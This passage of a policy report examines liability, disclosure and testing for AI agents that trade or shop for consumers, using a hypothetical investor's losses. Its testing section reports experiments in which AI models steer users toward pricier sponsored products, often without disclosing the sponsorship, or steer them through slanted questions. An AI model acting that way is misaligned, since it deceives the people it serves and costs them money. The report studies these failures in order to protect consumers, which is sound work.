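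A UK broker that accepts orders from an unlicensed company's agent could face the same argument. The customer would have to show that the company was carrying on a regulated activity and that this activity led to the agreement with the broker. A court can still enforce the agreement if that would be just, and it will consider whether the broker knew that the company was breaking the law. Nobody appears to have tested this argument in a case involving an AI agent, but the risk gives brokers a strong reason to check who runs an agent before connecting it.

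The FCA wants regulated firms to make similar checks. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions, and what liability they would take on by doing so.

In the United States, an AI company may argue that it is closer to a publisher than to an investment adviser. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v SEC* (1985) that a publisher of investment newsletters did not have to register as an adviser, because it offered the same general commentary to every subscriber. That reasoning could protect a chatbot company that answers general questions about investing, but it applies poorly to an agent that picks shares for a customer's account based on her goals.

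### Whether liability would deter useful products

Developers of general-purpose tools cannot foresee everything people will do with them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, made this argument in 2024 when he dissented from the agency's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He warned that punishing a developer because others might misuse a versatile tool would discourage innovation. The FTC cancelled the settlement order in late 2025, after he had become chair.

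In trading, this argument implies that a developer liable for every bad investment might stop its model from handling money at all. Careful users would then lose a useful service because of other people's losses.

Rytr's critics feared that its customers would deceive other people, whereas Maya used her agent for its advertised purpose and lost her own money. Her use was easy to foresee, because someone had to build or permit the connection to her broker. A company that isn't liable for unusual uses of a model can still be liable for a connection it advertises to investors.

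Suppose a general assistant has 10 million subscribers, 2 per cent of them use it to trade, and each trader expects to lose $80 a year, as in the earlier example. Compensating them would cost $16 million in an average year, or $1.60 per subscriber, which a company could easily add to a subscription of $20 a month. But if a single fault cost all 200,000 traders $8,000 each, compensation would total $1.6 billion, and that might well persuade a company to block trading. The argument about deterrence is therefore strongest for faults that affect many accounts at once.

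The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among ten gaps it finds in the UK's approach to AI.

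The human rights committee's concern applies to a small company that builds a trading app on a model it can't inspect. It applies less well to Maya's deployer in version A, because that company could have required the agent to ask about the deposit, whoever built the model. Holding the deployer responsible for that omission would leave developers free to offer general-purpose models. The case for protecting the developer is even stronger in version B if the deployer added the commission without telling the developer.

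## Experiments and surveys on whether disclosure protects consumers

If Maya sues, the deployer will probably point to the warnings she accepted when she linked the agent. How much those warnings should count against her depends partly on whether disclosure protects consumers. For a notice to protect her, she has to read and understand it while she can still act on it, and she needs to have a better option.

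Disclosure can also help people who never read it, if a company drops a practice to avoid revealing it. Experiments support this effect more strongly than they support the idea that consumers use disclosures to protect themselves.

### How few people open the terms

Some economists argue that most buyers don't need to read contracts. In a competitive market, a minority who read them may be enough to stop sellers from using bad terms, because sellers don't want to lose those customers. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested this informed-minority hypothesis in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies.

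Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If people who sign up for a trading agent behave the same way, 10 to 20 of every 10,000 will open the terms. A deployer would be unlikely to rewrite its contract to keep 20 customers. People may read more carefully when their savings are at stake, but the rate would have to be many times higher to give deployers much reason to change their terms.

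Comparing sellers online takes little effort, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is reading and understanding the terms rather than finding them. A more prominent link to the terms would therefore help little. Even customers who read the terms of the trading agents launched in 2026 might find no better option, because all the US brokers offering them leave the customer responsible for what the agent does.

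*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that we stop expecting consumers to read everything. Sellers could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they put it in a warning box with a standard government border. They would have to leave terms that consumers already expect out of the box and list the rest in order of importance. A term making Maya responsible for trades she never saw would be a good candidate for the box, as would one about a hidden commission.

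In four studies, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found that clauses people had skipped when signing harmed them psychologically once they discovered the deception. A user who finds the sentence "all investment decisions are yours" after a loss might wrongly conclude that she has no claim.

### A form that people liked but misunderstood

In 2018 the SEC tested a draft of Form CRS, a short summary of services, fees, conflicts and legal duties that brokers and advisers must now give retail investors. It hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to run an online survey and hold interviews in Denver and Pittsburgh. The SEC said the survey covered more than 1,800 people. The IAA, a trade association for investment advisers, counted 1,460 completed surveys and 31 interviews.

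Nearly 90 per cent of survey respondents said a disclosure form for brokers and advisers would help them make informed decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don’t understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. But the interviews showed that people had not absorbed what they read.

The Consumer Federation of America (2018), which campaigned for stricter duties on brokers, collected examples from RAND's report in a letter to the SEC. Some interviewees had never heard the word "fiduciary", and others didn't know what it meant in this context. One person seemed to understand the section on fees, but then said advisers had more incentive than brokers to encourage frequent trading. Brokers usually have more incentive, because they often earn a commission on each trade. Some interviewees found the list of conflicts reassuring because it suggested the firm was honest.

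Thirty-one interviews cannot show how common these mistakes are, and the SEC revised the form before adopting it in 2019. The more lasting lesson is that asking people for their opinion of a notice does not test whether they understand it. The IAA's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report Regarding Investor Testing* pointed out that RAND itself acknowledged the survey was not designed to measure comprehension objectively. A deployer that reports that 90 per cent of its users found a warning helpful has the same gap in its evidence. To measure understanding, it could ask them who would pay if the agent bought the wrong shares.

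### A true statement that led to worse choices

Even an accurate disclosure that people read can mislead them. In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. Lenders often pay a broker more for a loan with a higher interest rate, and the department worried that brokers were keeping this money instead of using it to reduce borrowers' upfront costs.

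In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, FTC economists Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested these disclosures on about 500 recent mortgage customers, randomly divided into five groups of 103 or 104. All the customers saw the costs of two hypothetical loans and had to say which was cheaper and which they would choose. Three of the five groups also saw a version of the disclosure, which appeared only on the broker's loan.

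When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90 per cent of the people who saw no disclosure correctly identified it as cheaper. Among those who saw a disclosure, the figure was 63 to 72 per cent, depending on the wording. Between 16 and 27 per cent of those who saw a disclosure said they would choose the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3 per cent of those who did not.

The researchers also showed all participants two loans that cost the same. At least 95 per cent of those who saw no disclosure recognised this, but only about half of those who saw one did. Most people who thought one loan was cheaper picked the direct lender's, which came with no disclosure. FTC staff had warned that the disclosure would draw attention to the broker's pay and away from the cost of the loan.

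The forms were shorter than real ones, so people were more likely to notice the disclosure. The results therefore apply to borrowers who notice and read it, since it neither confuses nor informs those who don't.

The same could happen with agents if only some companies had to disclose commissions. Suppose a registered adviser's agent costs $150 a year in total, including a disclosed $40 commission, while an unregistered company's agent costs $180 with no disclosure. Some users would probably choose the $180 agent because they would think the $40 was charged on top of the $150.

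A better notice would focus on what the customer pays. According to the FTC, a later study by the same two economists found that redesigned mortgage forms significantly helped consumers recognise the cost of a loan. In version B, telling Maya that a product costs her $90 a year more than a similar one would help her more than telling her that the deployer "may receive commissions".

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict and gave worse advice

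Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied how disclosure affects advisers as well as clients. Volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate estimates. Better-informed advisers gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were too high. In one version, the estimators learned about this conflict of interest.

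The advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. These estimators made some allowance for bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate. An adviser may also feel less obliged to be honest because the client has been warned. In a follow-up study, participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict.

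Clients may also feel pressure to follow advice they distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked people to choose between two dice games with prizes. One game was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers would win a prize only if the person chose the worse one. Among people whose advisers recommended the worse game, 81 per cent chose it when the adviser disclosed this conflict of interest, compared with 52 per cent when they did not know about it.

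These people said they trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt or that they didn't want the adviser to win anything. They were less likely to follow the bad advice if they could choose in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

This social pressure is probably weaker when the adviser is software and the user is alone with a phone. The other findings may carry over better. The people who decide how an AI agent ranks products might feel more comfortable favouring a partner once the terms mention commissions. Clients in the experiments discounted biased advice too little, and they would have no chance to discount it if an agent acted alone, as when Maya's agent has already bought the shares.

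In other experiments, disclosure worked better when clients could punish biased advisers or learn from many rounds of feedback. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that favourable experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. An investor has trouble telling a biased recommendation from an unlucky one.

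A second opinion can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave biased advice less weight only when they received unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was clearly wrong.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition can replace disclosure only if clients eventually find out who misled them. Maya would see only that she had lost money, and an honest agent could also have lost money in those months.

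### When advisers could turn the conflict down

In most of these experiments, researchers gave advisers a conflict of interest they could not avoid. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let some advisers refuse the conflict, and disclosure then protected clients.

In two experiments, advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. Their clients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within ten. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the client guessed too high. In the second, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose between earning $5 if the client's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

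| Result | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict imposed:** average exaggeration in the advice | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| **Conflict imposed:** client's average earnings | $1.37 | $0.65 |
| **Conflict optional:** advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| **Conflict optional:** average exaggeration in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| **Conflict optional:** client's average earnings | $0.71 | $1.73 |

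The first experiment again found that disclosure makes advice worse, though the difference in clients' earnings could have been due to chance. In the second, about half as many advisers accepted a conflict of interest when they had to disclose it, and their clients did better. Most of the advisers who turned it down gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Without disclosure, 39 per cent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 per cent when disclosure was compulsory and 23 per cent when it was voluntary. But in the voluntary case, the researchers told clients whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and outside a laboratory nobody is likely to tell Maya that a deployer has said nothing about its commissions.

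A company with revenue targets would lose more by refusing commissions than a volunteer who gives up a few dollars. Still, Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier research on public disclosure, such as health and safety warnings, which found that the benefits usually came from changes in how those who had to disclose behaved. A deployer might refuse commissions if every order had to show the amount, because "no commissions" would then be a selling point. It would have much less reason to refuse them if it could mention them once, in terms of service that almost nobody opens.

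### What UK consumers believe about their protection

The survey behind the Mills Review, published in the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, shows how much a notice about AI agents would have to correct. In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account. Each respondent read about one of five financial services at three levels of autonomy and said whether they would use it.

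Thirty-six per cent said they would definitely or probably use AI that only made recommendations, 30 per cent AI that asked permission before each action, and 20 per cent AI that acted on its own within goals or instructions they had set. For saving and investing, the figures were 34, 28 and 20 per cent. The products were hypothetical, so the answers show interest rather than future use.

The survey also asked what people could do if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose AI tool, such as ChatGPT, for investment advice. There is no formal route to compensation in this situation, but only 40 per cent knew that. Another 39 per cent didn't know their options, and 21 per cent wrongly thought they had a right to complain to the company or could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

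Among people who already used AI for their finances, 39 per cent answered correctly, about the same as everyone else, and 41 per cent chose a wrong answer. They were less likely than others to say they didn't know and more likely to believe in protection that doesn't exist.

The survey compared regular AI users who trusted AI to avoid misleading them, or to admit when it didn't know something, with regular users who didn't. Fifty-one per cent of the trusting group would use autonomous AI for their finances, compared with 21 per cent of the sceptics. The trusting group was also more likely to believe, wrongly, that they would have a way to complain about bad AI advice (39 per cent, compared with 18 per cent).

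Mills also reports on eight focus groups that the FCA held in London and Leeds in March 2026. Many participants assumed that safeguards for AI in finance were already in place. A warning about mistakes would correct that assumption only if it also explained who would pay for them.

In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who were investing or considering it. Of these, 73 per cent recognised that AI can give inaccurate information, so a general warning would tell most of them nothing new. According to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA*, 86 per cent understood the importance of checking AI's sources. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports attitudes, so it doesn't show how many people actually check.

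In the Yonder survey, 78 per cent of those who had used AI when investing in shares or funds said they had compared its advice with other information. This habit protects someone who uses AI as an adviser, but it does not help Maya, whose agent buys the shares before she sees its choice.

### One consent for many decisions

Traditional disclosure comes before a particular decision, as when a borrower sees the cost of a loan before deciding whether to sign. Maya agreed once, when she linked the agent, and the agent could then make hundreds of decisions under that agreement.

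A customer comparing two funds on a website can notice that the more expensive one appears first, but Maya can't see the options her agent rejected. Telling her that the deployer earns commissions would therefore not help her judge whether those commissions affected the purchase.

The agent may also accept disclosures for Maya. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of an agent that agrees to a website's terms and conditions without asking the user for approval. US law may hold the user to a contract that only software has processed, so Maya could have formally accepted a warning that never appeared on her screen.

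The consumer group Which? told the Mills Review that the standard of caution the law expects of consumers may become obsolete with autonomous agents. The law can reasonably expect care from a customer who examines a product before buying it. For Maya, the equivalent would be taking care when she chose the agent and set its limits, but she did both before she could see how it behaved.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that deployers get the user's consent again before certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive areas such as financial services. They don't want approval for every step, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Whether this would work depends on how carefully people read what they approve.

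### What people do with approval prompts

The best data on approvals come from programming, where agents have been widely used the longest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for users' resulting tendency to approve requests without properly considering them.

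Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate could be high because nearly all the commands are safe, so the company also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

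Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the dangerous command. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved and missed six that they had rejected.

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to stop interrupting users, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so Maya might look harder at an order that would spend $16,000 of her savings. But a bad share purchase looks no different from a good one, whereas the testers were professionals reviewing clearly dangerous commands.

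Users also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without manual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its steps compared with 5 per cent for beginners, so they were not simply being careless. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each action and step in when they see something going wrong. That works for a programmer who is watching and can undo a change, but less well for someone who opens a trading app once a week.

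Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch dangerous ones, because they may reject a plan simply because they dislike the approach. A deployer could therefore ask Maya to approve one plan, such as "put 80 per cent of the account into one sector, which could leave you without your deposit", instead of forty separate orders.

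Anthropic has moved away from individual approvals. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Several brokers let customers connect Claude to their accounts, but the test included no trades. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. Buying too many shares in one sector is none of these, so a check for trading would need its own rules.

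### Limits set in advance and alerts afterwards

Supporters of disclosure can reply that one-off warnings and constant prompts are bad designs. The autonomous services in the Yonder survey had a better design, in which users set goals and limits beforehand and the AI notified them after each action.

Unlike a warning, a limit works even when the user isn't paying attention. Maya would have needed to understand the risk only once, when she set the limit.

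But people often set limits too loosely. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Five per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Many may not have realised how much they were allowing, since a rule that permits one programming language in effect permits everything that language can do.

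A limit in dollars is much easier to understand, but it can still fail to guard against the danger. A cap of $1,000 per order would not have stopped Maya's agent from buying $16,000 of shares in sixteen orders. A cap on each sector would have stopped it, but unless the deployer set one by default, Maya would have had to know why it mattered and set it herself.

Notices sent after each action come too late to prevent it, but the user can sometimes reverse it. The user can also then think without anyone waiting for an answer, which helped people resist bad advice in the dice experiment.

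Too many notices would probably cause the same fatigue as too many prompts. Maya would be better off with one alert tied to her goal. An alert after a 10 per cent fall in the shares, when her account would have been worth $18,400, could have explained that another large fall could cost her the deposit. She would then have had time to sell and keep more than the $15,000 she needed. The deployer would have to store her deadline and check it against the account to send this alert, and software that can do that could also have flagged the original order.

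Activity logs do even less than warnings to protect users while an agent is acting, since someone who doesn't read a two-page warning won't read a record of every step. Logs are mainly useful after a loss, but the reasons an agent recorded might not be the real ones, so an investigator would want to compare them with what the agent did in other accounts.

### Disclosures for software and auditors

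Much of the trouble with disclosure comes from the limits of human attention, which software doesn't share. An agent could read every contract in full and reject any with unusual charges. If enough agents did this, they could become the informed minority that Bakos and colleagues failed to find among human shoppers, and sellers would have a reason to improve their terms.

This depends on whose interests the agent serves. A notice about commissions would be useless to Maya's agent in version B, because the company that earns the commission also decides how the agent uses the information. Agents can also have biases that nobody intended. An independent reader, such as a broker's system or an auditor, would be a better check.

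Genasci Smith and colleagues want platforms to be able to verify, before accepting an agent's request, who the user is, which company runs the agent, and what the user has authorised it to do. The agent would carry a digital credential that is valid for only one task and that the user can cancel immediately. If Maya's credential allowed $5,000 of share purchases, her broker's computers could reject the $16,000 order without anyone having to read anything.

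The technical standards for this are still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on them in February 2026. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would have NIST develop protocols for such credentials and the FTC keep a register of trusted companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the draft doesn't require registered companies to use the resulting standard. Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol, which Robinhood uses to connect outside agents.

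Like the signed mandates in Google's payment protocol, these credentials work best for clear limits. Someone would still have to turn Maya's sentence about the deposit into a number a computer can check.

An auditor who can compare many accounts may be best placed to detect hidden commissions. Suppose an agent buys a fund for 30 per cent of users with similar goals, and the figure rises to 55 per cent in the month the fund starts paying the deployer. A user who sees only their own purchase could not notice this change, but an auditor with the logs and payment dates could. The auditor would still have to rule out other causes, such as a cut in the fund's fees.

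Genasci Smith and colleagues expect individual lawsuits to miss most steering of this kind, because users can't see it and usually lose little each. They propose that companies also report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial losses, with shorter deadlines for worse cases.

### The same notice as a shield and as evidence

A disclosure can help regulators even if it does almost nothing for the consumers who receive it. Probably few of Wealthfront's or Betterment's clients studied what the firms published about tax losses, but the SEC could compare those statements with what the software did, and it won penalties because they didn't match. If a company publishes a false description of how its agent chooses investments, the description itself can be a violation.

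Unlike a notice meant to protect a reader, a notice that serves as evidence can be long and technical, but it has to be specific, dated and complete. "We may receive payments from partners" is too vague to prove wrong, whereas an investigator can use the logs to test a statement that the agent ignores commissions when it ranks funds.

Without a rule like the SEC's withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts, the deployer can honestly disclose the steering in version B and still continue it. The notice can also make the steering harder to challenge, because a regulator has no false statement to pursue and the deployer can argue that Maya agreed to it.

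The law can separate these two uses by requiring the deployer to disclose its commissions and keep the logs, without treating Maya's acceptance of the terms as consent to a particular trade. The SEC already stops investment advisers from relying on a client's consent when they should have known that the client didn't understand the conflict of interest. After the RAND interviews and the Yonder survey, a company that offers agents to the general public would struggle to claim that it expected most of its users to understand.

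## Tests of how AI agents behave when they act for a buyer or investor

Users rarely catch an agent's mistakes by reading notices or approving prompts, so it matters a lot whether someone could have found them by testing. A company can send an agent thousands of invented requests before Maya types her first one. Researchers have run such tests for shopping and investment advice, and their results show which failures a company should expect.

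Many of the shopping experiments used models that have since been replaced, so their error rates are out of date. Researchers can still use the same methods to find mistakes in current agents.

### Choosing a product

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time and asked AI agents to pick one. When the shopper specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models almost always obeyed. They made more mistakes when they had to notice an advantage themselves. If one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. If one was instead rated a tenth of a star higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 per cent of the time.

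A product's position on the page also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues tested a longer task in a simulated market, where agents searched for restaurants, asked about prices and facilities, and paid. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search gave them the three best matches. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first offer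 60 to 100 per cent of the time, which suggests that they often didn't compare offers.

In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, did well on a much easier task. It chose between two invented products, with three features each, after asking the shopper one question. It kept to the budget in every case, and after a neutral question its choices were almost as good as possible. These results do not show how well the model would choose among thousands of shares.

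### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how easily a company could steer an agent, as the deployer does in version B of Maya's case. They asked 23 models to recommend flights and gave each an instruction that encouraged, but did not require, it to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

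Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. When the models suggested a sponsored alternative, they did not mention the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended sponsors less often than most models but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking an agent's answers would not have revealed the bias.

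A deployer cannot assume that adding an instruction will solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90 per cent of the time.

In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of being chosen by the AI models from 10 per cent to 8 or 9 per cent. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised it to between 20 and 43 per cent. An agent may therefore give less weight to a seller's advertisement yet still follow the shop's recommendation or its deployer's instructions.

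### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
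| Chatbot listed them first, without persuasion | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intention | 40.7% |

The difference the warning and labels made could have been due to chance. Without labels, only 22 per cent of people reported noticing any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them.

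The steering did not clearly leave people with books they valued less. When offered $1 for their book, people who had dealt with a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept it was about 5 percentage points lower. A buyer of a high-fee fund, by contrast, may be satisfied with it for years without realising how much it costs.

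A company could also influence the choice through the questions its agent asks. In Li's experiment, telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform benefited from one product did not change any choices. Li then told it to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's. The share of choices that went to the sponsored product rose from 40 to 70 per cent, even though the model making the final choice didn't know which product was sponsored.

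In one example, an agent chooses between two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, but pair A is much better on a feature the agent never asks about. Two shoppers say comfort matters more to them than battery life, and both get pair B. That is the right choice for one of them, but the other cares most about the feature the agent didn't ask about and should have received pair A. Their conversations are identical, so an auditor could not tell from the transcripts which shopper got the wrong pair.

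The experiment used 40 artificial cases and a deliberately extreme harmful instruction. It shows that a company could steer customers this way, but it doesn't show that any company does.

### Amazon's shopping agent

Amazon has a commercial reason to influence what its agent buys. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Buy for Me, an agent Amazon introduced in April 2025 that buys products from other retailers' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon combined it with other features into Alexa for Shopping, which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and voice data to recommend and buy products.

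Amazon gains if shoppers stay in its app, because it can collect data even on purchases from competitors. It also sells products itself and earns money from advertisers. Amazon does not tell shoppers how the agent compares its products with others or how much its profits and advertising deals affect the comparison.

None of this proves that the agent steers shoppers. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a potential conflict but do not report tests of the agent's choices. Amazon could lose customers if its agent regularly chose badly. To detect steering, an investigator would need to change which seller paid Amazon while keeping the products and requests the same. Amazon could run that experiment, but an outsider doesn't control the payments and may not know about them.

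### Means, deadlines and tolerance for loss

Legal standards for investment advice require advisers to consider the client's whole situation. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether AI models do this. They gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investment products, then measured how well each fact about a client predicted the recommended portfolio.

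For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the predictive weight. Age and investment timeline mattered much less, and income hardly mattered. The largest model, GPT-5.4, took more of the client's circumstances into account. Searching the web made the portfolios more diversified, but with all three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

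If Maya's agent worked like most of these models, the words "moderate risk" would have affected her portfolio more than "in eight months". That could explain why an agent might put too much of her deposit into shares, but not why it would buy shares in only one sector, because the models in the study produced reasonably diversified portfolios.

The flight experiments tested whether models took account of what a user could afford. The models recommended the expensive flight 21 per cent of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper one, and 32 per cent of the time when the user could afford neither. Stronger models mostly avoided this mistake when the user could afford the cheaper flight, but in a separate test GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71 per cent of the time.

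Checking an answer with the client can help an AI adviser avoid acting on a mistake. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one scripted test, a client gave a different answer about risk and the adviser asked whether it was right. If the client corrected the answer, the change in the recommended share of stocks shrank from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9. If the client confirmed it, the advice still changed. The researchers supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether agents would ask it on their own.

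Whether an agent asks the user before buying depends partly on the deployer's instructions. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when shopping agents should buy, instructed the agent to complete the purchase and avoid contacting the user unless necessary. It also describes a safeguard in which a second, cheaper model reads the shopper's concern and the product information. If the evidence is insufficient, the most the agent can do is ask for confirmation. A similar check for Maya could compare the proposed order with her deadline.

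### The same client on two different days

Bakshi and colleagues also measured how much advice changes when a client repeats the same information. They asked the models twice for advice for each of 200 real US households. The recommended share of stocks differed by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On Maya's $20,000, that would be a difference of $120 to $840.

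But people do not always describe themselves the same way. In a US survey that asked households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, 41 per cent chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave the models both answers for 800 households and kept all other facts the same. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, or $4,800 to $7,000 for an account like Maya's.

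The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, so some people may really have changed their minds. But answers collected six months apart, with no crisis in between, produced similar swings in advice. The researchers estimate that the swings would have been 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller if the models had allowed for how unreliable such answers are. Telling the models to act in the client's best interest made little difference.

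Warning the models that the answer might be unreliable made some of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4 per cent to 22 per cent for clients who had said they would take no risk. Someone saving for a deposit might be much worse off as a result.

### Compared with human advisers

Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to a client's stated risk tolerance as advice from professional and lay human advisers did. Earlier research found that human advisers often recommend similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

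A human adviser might therefore give Maya steadier advice, but partly by paying less attention to what makes her different. The comparison doesn't show which kind of advice is better, and it leaves out the effect of human advisers' commissions.

For many people with $20,000, the realistic alternative to an AI agent is no adviser. Robo-advisers improved the portfolios of some inexperienced investors. But the studies by Ross and Lo and by Bakshi and colleagues examined recommendations, not what happened to clients who followed them, so they cannot show whether people do better with an AI agent than on their own.

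### Trading contests with real money

In recent public contests, leading AI models traded shares, cryptocurrency and other assets with real money. Adoni reported in August 2026 that most of them lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given the same instructions.

The losses are weak evidence about skill because returns over a few weeks depend mostly on luck. Suppose an agent's skill adds 5 percentage points a year to its return, while luck typically moves that return up or down by 20 points a year. Over four weeks, skill adds about 0.4 points and luck typically moves the return by about 5.5. The agent would beat an equally volatile rival with no skill only 52 per cent of the time. Distinguishing its skill from luck with reasonable confidence would take about 64 years of returns.

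Picking the winner of a contest makes it harder to tell skill from luck. If ten agents with no skill traded independently for four weeks, the best of them would beat the market by about 8.5 percentage points on average. A company could truthfully advertise that result even though its agent had no skill.

Excessive trading shows up much sooner because its costs don't depend on luck. An agent that replaces everything in a $20,000 account each trading day, at a cost of 0.1 per cent each time, spends about $400 in four weeks. Testers can also easily detect inconsistent decisions by giving several copies of the agent the same instructions and prices at the same time. Inconsistency may matter more in trading than the small differences in repeated advice suggest, because an agent that trades every day has many chances to decide differently.

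### Who could have found the failures first

The table compares what each party could have discovered before a serious loss, assuming the user's messages go to the deployer and the platform sees only the orders.

| Failure | Developer | Deployer | Platform | User |
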